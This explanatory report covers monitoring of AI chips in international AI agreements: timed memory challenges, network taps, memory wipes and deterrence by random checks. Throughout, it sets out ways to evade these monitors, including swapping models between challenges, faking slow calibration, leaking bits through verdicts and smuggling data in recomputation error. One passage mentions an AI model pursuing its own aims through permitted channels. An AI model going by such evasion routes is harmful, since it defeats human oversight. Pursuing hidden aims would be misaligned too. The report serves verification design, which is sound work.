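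### How often is often enough

Each absence includes two loads, one to bring in the other model and one to restore the approved model. Fast software can load a 217 GB shard from host memory onto a GB300 in 2.1 seconds, so a 30-second absence leaves about 26 seconds for hidden work, and a 5-second absence leaves less than one second. Shorter intervals therefore make cheating less productive as well as riskier. If the prover copies the weights from other GPUs instead, each load takes only 0.3 seconds, and even short absences leave useful time for hidden work.

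To be certain of catching every absence, the verifier would have to send challenges closer together than the shortest possible absence. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) considers this approach for small devices, to catch malware that comes and goes between checks. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".) In its toy example, the checks take up almost 80% of the processor's time, which makes the approach impractical. On the GB300, the shortest absence would consist of two 0.3-second copies, so the verifier would have to send a challenge at least every 0.6 seconds. If one in a million challenges failed by mistake, 100,000 chips would produce 14,400 false alarms a day.

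Random challenges can be much less frequent if the verifier only wants to catch hidden jobs above a certain size. With exponential intervals, the expected number of missed challenges is the total time absent, added up over all chips, divided by the average interval. To have a 95% chance of at least one miss, the verifier needs

average interval ≤ total time absent ÷ 3

A job that occupies 1,000 chips for ten hours uses 10,000 chip-hours. The verifier could detect it by challenging each chip about once every 3,300 hours, or four and a half months. The whole fleet of 100,000 chips would face about 720 challenges a day, and a one-in-a-million failure rate would cause about one false alarm every four years.

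One missed challenge may not convince anyone, since the prover can blame a fault. To expect ten misses from the same job, the verifier still needs to challenge each chip only about once every six weeks. Challenges every minute are useful mainly for catching small jobs, or for showing which model was on a chip around the time it answered a particular customer.

### What the challenges cost

Challenges take up a share of a chip's time equal to the length of one challenge divided by the average interval between them. If the chip stops other work for a 21 ms read once a minute, it loses 0.035% of its time. A half-second check like *SAGE*'s takes 0.8% at the same interval. Kovah and colleagues found that running their 111 ms check every two seconds slowed heavy calculations on their PCs by 4.8%, while running it every two minutes had no noticeable effect. They kept the check to around 100 ms so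 that users wouldn't notice the pause.

The lost time can be much greater under tensor parallelism, where a pause on one chip stops the whole group. If a model is split over 72 chips and the verifier sends each chip a half-second challenge once a minute, with no two challenges overlapping, the group stops for 36 seconds of every minute. Challenging all the chips at once brings the loss back to 0.8%.

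The verifier needs computing power too. Recomputing 144 million hashes a day, each covering 70 GB, would keep about 35 H100s busy even at full memory speed. The verifier could instead time every answer but recompute only a random sample, as long as the prover can't tell which answers will be recomputed.

A chip can be challenged on one schedule and report to the verifier on another. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a check in which a small device measures its own memory on a schedule and stores the results for the verifier to collect later. Malware can go undetected if it arrives and leaves between two measurements, so the time between them limits how long it can stay. If a measurement does catch it, the verifier finds out at the next collection. Measuring at irregular times makes the checks harder for malware to avoid.

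A verifier's probe beside a rack of AI chips could work similarly, sending challenges every minute and reporting once a day. It would need a clock that the prover can't change. Carpent and colleagues describe how malware that can turn back the clock could delete the measurement that exposes it and then leave, so that a clean measurement replaces the deleted one.

### Recalibrating for new chips

Chip makers have improved memory and links at different rates. The table shows how fast one chip can receive data from each place, in terabytes per second.

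| Chip | Own HBM | Neighbouring GPU | Host memory | HBM ÷ neighbour | HBM ÷ host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 0.45 | 0.064 | 7 | 52 |
| B200 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.064 | 9 | 125 |
| Rubin, in the NVL72 rack | 22 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 12 | 24 |

The B200's memory and NVLink speeds are the server totals in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) divided by the server's eight GPUs. The table assumes PCIe 5 for the B200 because the later B300 was the first data-centre GPU to support PCIe 6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. PCIe 6 doubles the speed from host memory, which cuts the B300's last ratio to about 63. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives preliminary figures of 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink in both directions combined. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists 1.8 TB/s in both directions for the link to the processor.

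The ratio for host memory more than doubled from the H100 to the B200, then fell by a factor of five on Rubin. A fixed deadline can become too long on newer chips because copies take less time, even though the ratio for a neighbouring GPU has risen steadily, which seems to favour the verifier. Suppose the verifier set a deadline of 100 ms for a 70 GB shard on the H100, where a copy from a neighbour takes 156 ms and misses it. The same copy takes 78 ms on the B200 and 39 ms on Rubin, so it meets the deadline on both. On Rubin, even a copy from host memory meets it, at 78 ms.

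The verifier can shorten the deadline on newer chips, but the margin for setting it is narrower. Copying the 70 GB from a neighbour takes 135 ms longer than reading it locally on the H100, 69 ms longer on the B200 and 36 ms longer on Rubin, while delays on the verifier's network may not have improved at all. Larger shards widen the margin. If the shard fills all 288 GB of a Rubin chip, the local read takes 13 ms and the copy 160 ms, so the margin is about as wide as on the H100.

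Published specifications are too unreliable to set the honest time from. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) reports that NVIDIA originally announced 13 TB/s for Rubin's memory and later raised this to about 22 TB/s. NVIDIA gives 19.2 TB/s in one account and 22 TB/s in another. A verifier who relied on the first announcement would expect a full read of the memory to take 22 ms, but at 22 TB/s it takes 13 ms. In the extra 9 ms, the prover could fetch 16 GB from a neighbouring chip, enough to hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

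Software changes can make a deadline obsolete even when the hardware stays the same. Faster hashing lets an honest chip finish sooner, so the old deadline leaves time to spare. Faster hashing could also use up the narrow margin in samdorey's memory wipe. A new driver can instead make honest chips miss the deadline. The verifier should therefore measure again after any major update, and also at regular intervals, because the prover may not announce software improvements.

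Kovah and colleagues suggest three ways to establish the normal response time. A software vendor can list the normal time for each type of processor, the verifier can measure each machine when the check is first installed, or the customer can measure one machine of each hardware type that is known to be clean. A regulator should not rely on measurements of the prover's own machines, because the prover can answer slowly on purpose. If its H100s take 60 ms instead of 21 ms during calibration, and the regulator bases the deadline on that time, the prover gains 39 ms, enough to fetch 17.6 GB over NVLink.

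The verifier is safer measuring chips under its own control, using the fastest code it can write or obtain. It should also measure several chips. One of the 31 PCs varied about three times as much as the next most variable. If Kovah and colleagues had taken their limit from that PC, their test attack would have exceeded it by about 0.6 ms on average, instead of about 1.7 ms.

### Model updates, broken chips and who sets the numbers

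Operators update their models, and an honest update looks just like a swap. The operator can announce the change and commit to the new weights beforehand, but if the verifier pauses challenges for too long, the operator could easily abuse the break. Ten unchecked minutes per chip per week, across 100,000 chips, add up to about 16,700 chip-hours a week, equivalent to about 99 chips doing hidden work all the time. The verifier can instead keep sending challenges throughout the update and accept answers from either the old or the new model, so that a chip is excused only for the few seconds it takes to load the new one.

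Broken chips could cause far more missed challenges than bad timing does. If one chip in a thousand is out of service, 100 chips miss every challenge, or 144,000 misses a day. The verifier needs to take these chips off the schedule without letting the operator use them for secret work. It could require the operator to switch off or disconnect any chip reported as broken, have inspectors confirm this, and make the chip pass a challenge before it returns to service. The miss that revealed the fault would stay on record, because otherwise the operator could excuse any missed challenge by reporting a fault afterwards.

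Neither side should choose all the numbers alone. The operator benefits from a long deadline and infrequent challenges, while a verifier who sets the deadline too short can accuse an honest operator whenever it likes. The two sides could agree on a method, including the test code, the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the number of misses that triggers an investigation. Measurements on the actual chips would then determine the deadline. Only the verifier should choose the challenge times, because anyone who knows them in advance could help the operator avoid detection.

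The two sides also have to agree on what happens after an alarm. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for testing to find the typical causes of false alarms, then a procedure in which the prover discloses progressively more until both sides can tell whether the cause was a fault or cheating. A commenter on the draft objects that a cheating prover could stay within the normal rate of false alarms, and the verifier would learn to ignore anomalies. An agreed limit on misses across the whole fleet would restrict this. If each chip is challenged at exponential intervals averaging one minute, each minute a chip is absent adds one expected miss. A total of 56 chip-minutes of hidden work a day across all 100,000 chips would therefore raise the expected daily number of misses from 144 to 200.

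## Use in verifying agreements on AI

Suppose the United States and China agree that their data centres may run only approved models and may not train new ones. Each country would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers brought such an agreement closer by asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims a country might have to prove: that certain chips run models but never train them, that the model on those chips passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses agreed code and data.

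A memory challenge most directly tests which model is present, but it can also make training harder by taking up memory. Training all of a model's weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips also store the planned adjustment to each weight and running averages of past adjustments. Running the model takes only one or two bytes per parameter. A commenter on *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that requiring the registered weights to stay in GPU memory would leave too little space for training, but this depends on how full the memory is. One 16-bit copy of Llama 2 70B on a server with eight H100s leaves 500 GB free, enough to train a 25-billion-parameter model. To prevent this, the verifier would have to fill most of that space with a reserved block, leaving the operator less memory for handling conversations.

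Memory challenges are of little use for checking a permitted training run. The weights change every few seconds, so the prover can't commit to them in advance. Under an older proposal, the chip's firmware would save occasional snapshots of the weights, and inspectors would later compare them with records of the run.

### Network taps as the main evidence

Several of the timing figures above come from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He designed the system for the hardest case, in which each government works with all of its companies and neither side trusts the other's chips. The equipment has to fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less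 than 1%.

Most of the evidence comes from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable:

1. A glass splitter copies the light in each fibre that connects a group of servers to the outside, and the tap hashes the copied traffic.
2. Both sides receive the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic and recomputes the hashes from it, to make sure that the tap sent out nothing else.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover brings the matching traffic to a sealed facility on its own premises, where three sets of computers, trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party respectively, each rerun the work.
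4. The facility releases a verdict only if all three agree.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails outright. If the computers can't reproduce a result, or get different results, the two sides investigate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap of this kind, in which processors check the hashes without relying on one another to be trustworthy.

Memory challenges are an optional second source of evidence in Cankaya's design. Taps record what moves in and out of the servers, so a hidden model that sends nothing out leaves no trace in their records. It does take up memory, which a challenge can test. Cankaya makes taps the default because a memory probe has to be much closer to the chips, which makes it more complicated and expensive to install.

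The two sources are more useful together. The verifier can rerun a sample of the declared work to estimate how much memory and computing time all of it needed, and compare that with what the machines have. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that accounting for more than 95% of either would be enough to make secret training impractical with current methods. But the remaining memory could still be enough to run a hidden model. Five per cent of the HBM in a Vera Rubin rack is about 1 TB, which could hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. That would leave almost no memory for conversations, so the model could serve only a few at a time.

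Cankaya also mentions "computational accounting", a method that was unpublished when he wrote. An auditor on the network fills a machine's HBM, ordinary memory and caches with its own data, then asks for the data at random positions under a deadline.

### Where the timer has to sit

Where the timer should go depends on which memories the verifier needs to tell apart. According to Cankaya, a slightly modified network tap might be enough to distinguish large groups of machines, since taps already record times precisely. Telling individual servers apart could require a probe at every server, which would be expensive. Most earlier timed checks, including *SAGE* and *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, kept the timer close to the device being checked. For their check on phones, Jakobsson and Johansson preferred a timer on the SIM card, whose connection is slow but very regular.

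The secrecy measures in Cankaya's design are another reason to put the timer inside the data centre. Everything sent to the verifier passes through a gateway that the prover controls. The gateway can release data in batches or at random times so that the timing can't carry secrets, but this also prevents a verifier outside the building from timing an answer to the millisecond. Other devices remove hidden messages from the servers' ordinary traffic and may change its timing too. The probe therefore has to sit on the servers' side of this equipment, generate nonces that the prover can't predict, and measure the delays itself.

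A memory probe then needs a secure way to report its results. Cankaya's taps don't send out timestamps, because someone could hide stolen data in the last digits. A probe could avoid this problem by reporting only whether each answer was on time.

### Deterrence by random checks

Two governments with the world's best hackers can't make every form of cheating physically impossible. Cankaya relies on deterrence instead, using an idea that the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call the covert adversary. This is a party that wants to cheat but has to appear honest. It is deterred if

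chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

A single failure exposes a government that is cheating on an agreement, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If each hidden job has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance of completing fifty of them unnoticed is about 8%. Random checks can therefore deter cheating even if any single check is likely to miss it.

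Cankaya acknowledges that a cheat can rehearse on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that work reliably. A prover could practise swapping models on its own chips until it knew exactly how long each swap took, but it still would not know when the next challenge would come.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after an alarm. The verifier can't tell from a late answer or a mismatched hash alone whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, cheating becomes safe. If it detects 10% of violations and can prove that only one in five of those was deliberate, the penalty has to be 50 times the gain from cheating, instead of the 10 times that would be enough if it could prove them all.

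Several commenters on the draft thought that false alarms would undermine its argument for deterrence. They were mainly concerned about its inspector agents, AI systems that would read samples of the recorded work and judge whether anyone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. These judgements will often be wrong, and a cheat could hide among the false alarms. A memory challenge gives a more definite result, because a wrong hash has few innocent explanations. But a sensible cheat would answer late or not at all, as an honest operator does when a network is congested or a machine crashes. The objection therefore applies to memory challenges too, so the parties need to agree on how many late or missing answers to allow across the fleet.

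The parties need to know how often honest machines fail before they can set such a limit. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that adds monitoring to two servers with eight H100s each and has an independent team try to defeat it. The team writes its own test plan without Lucid's review, and the results become public even if the monitoring fails. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s, and is working on memory wipes separately.

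Deterrence works only on cheaters who fear the consequences. One commenter asked about an AI model that pursues its own aims through permitted channels. A memory challenge would not detect this, because the weights in memory would be the approved ones.

### Memory wipes in Plan A

Memory wipes have a bigger role in Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Racks of AI chips would lose the fast network that connects them during training. Verifiers would recompute a sample of what the racks send out, wipe each rack's memory from time to time, and allow only approved data back in.

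In an online exchange in August 2026, a reviewer asked why it matters what a rack has in memory if verifiers check every bit it sends out. It would hardly matter if the checks were perfect, because the owner could never get anything useful out of a hidden model. One of the plan's authors replied that the wipes are mostly a backup for imperfect checks. Spare chips might do forbidden work and send out the results by a route the taps miss, or hide them in the small errors that recomputation tolerates.

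The reviewer had also suggested their own reason, that wipes limit what a rack can accumulate. Some training methods let each rack train alone for many steps and share its progress only occasionally, so a slow network doesn't stop them. A wipe erases all the progress a rack has made since the last wipe, except what it has already sent out. To continue, the rack has to bring that progress back in over the same slow network.

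*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a scheme that memory wipes could disrupt. A developer has 5% of its chips in secret data centres. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into running the model to generate attempts, so the developer does that on its declared chips and updates the weights on its secret ones. It has to smuggle the best attempts out, and the 1% error that current recomputation prototypes allow may be enough for this. It also has to keep loading new weights into the declared racks. Over a link limited to 100 KB/s, a 3 GB section of a model takes more than eight hours to arrive, so the section would never arrive complete if verifiers wiped the racks' memory every few minutes.

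Wipes are still far too slow for that. Amodo estimated that wiping a GB200 compute tray, excluding its drives, would take 43 minutes. A rack would take about as long because its trays can be wiped at the same time. The table shows what the operator would lose, and how much data could enter a rack between wipes at 100 KB/s and at 10 MB/s, the limit the reviewer considered.

| Working time between wipes | Time lost to wiping | Data in at 100 KB/s | Data in at 10 MB/s |
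|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 30 MB | 3 GB |
| 1 hour | 42% | 360 MB | 36 GB |
| 8 hours | 8% | 2.9 GB | 288 GB |
| 1 day | 3% | 8.6 GB | 864 GB |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 60 GB | 6 TB |

At 100 KB/s, a wipe every eight hours would barely stop the 3 GB transfer. But the developer could send only compressed changes to the weights. With hundredfold compression, which the post describes as achievable, the transfer shrinks to 30 MB and takes five minutes. The limit on incoming data may also have to be much higher than 100 KB/s. As the plan's author pointed out, models that operate computers or robots need to receive video, and a cheat could use that capacity to bring in new weights.

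Wiping a system that includes drives takes about a day, much longer than wiping one without them. The reviewer took Amodo's figures to mean that even a full wipe would leave about 110 TB of spare flash untouched in each rack. The plan's author replied that they had imagined allowing drives only outside the racks. After each wipe, a rack would load its model over a fast connection from a store of approved weights, and the verifier would have to ensure that nothing else could use that connection. According to samdorey's account of the tests, what a data centre with separate storage would look like and how to wipe it are still open questions.

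The author also suggested connecting the racks to a few servers under the verifier's control, which would fill a randomly chosen rack's memory with noise and read it back. At 4 TB/s, the speed mentioned in the exchange, the 30 TB of HBM and processor memory in a GB200 rack would take about 8 seconds to fill and another 8 to read. Restarting a large model with ordinary software takes minutes, so the restart would account for most of the downtime. Another suggestion was to clear the memory by cutting the rack's power, but traces of data can survive a brief power cut.

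Better training methods could make even frequent wipes ineffective. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* finds no strong argument ruling out methods that divide a model into many 10 MB parts, each small enough to load between wipes. It warns that powerful AI could find such methods quickly.

### Keeping the weights secret

Neither country will want to give the other its best models, but someone has to compare the contents of memory with the approved weights. In Cankaya's design, the verifier's computers handle the secret data inside the sealed facility but can't send anything out unobserved. Instructions come in over a one-way fibre. The prover receives a copy of everything the verifier's computers try to send and compares it with the output of its own computers. The prover's gateway then retransmits the approved data with a different laser, which removes any message hidden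 in the original light signal.

The verifier's computer can still leak one bit to the verifier by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, because the disagreement blocks the release. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Stealing a trillion-parameter model this way, at 8 bits per parameter, would take 250 years even at a thousand bits a second. But a new training technique or a customer's private message may take up only a few kilobytes, and Cankaya warns that leaks of less than ten bits could matter.

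Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the facility, because they let the prover show that a result came from the committed weights without revealing the weights. The proofs take a lot of computation. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. That delay would be acceptable for a memory challenge, since only the answer has to meet the deadline and the proof can follow hours later.

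Wipes and reserved blocks contain no secrets, so they are easier to agree on if the parties only need to limit free memory.

### A monitoring chip under the memory

Building a monitor into the hardware would avoid the need for a deadline. *Guaranteeable Memory* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing a small open-source chip beneath the HBM stacks in AI accelerators, where it would be hard to tamper with. The chip would monitor data moving in and out of memory. Without relying on the main processor, it could take snapshots of the memory's contents, record the GPU's instructions, and check random samples of the claimed work. Unlike a memory challenge, which shows only that the weights are present, the chip could also provide evidence about which weights the processor used.

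Manufacturers would have to build the monitor into new accelerators, whereas a memory challenge can work on chips already in use. Both countries would also have to trust the monitor. Cankaya advises the field to put little effort into developing processors that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without altering the layout. Such changes are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

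### Simpler alternatives and undeclared chips

The researcher who described the memory-exhaustion protocol in December 2025 doubted that the problem needed a software solution. The researcher suggested in the same note that it would be simpler to put the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician jointly set up each one to run a known model.

Joint installation would still require guards to prevent later tampering, but so does Cankaya's design, which assumes random inspections and continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. For a modest number of chips running one fixed model, joint installation may well be the better choice. The case for memory challenges is stronger when the chips must stay with their owners and the software changes often, because the verifier can keep testing after the technicians have left.

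No check on declared machines can reveal chips that the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter told Cankaya that his system requires, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of the design because he considers the solutions more political than technical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not cover undeclared hardware either.

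Plan A estimates that if China started a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* allows for a developer hiding 5% of its computing power, and notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden weapons had a median error of 15%. Memory checks can't stop the hidden chips from training a model, but they can make it harder for the developer to use the other 95% of its computing power to help.
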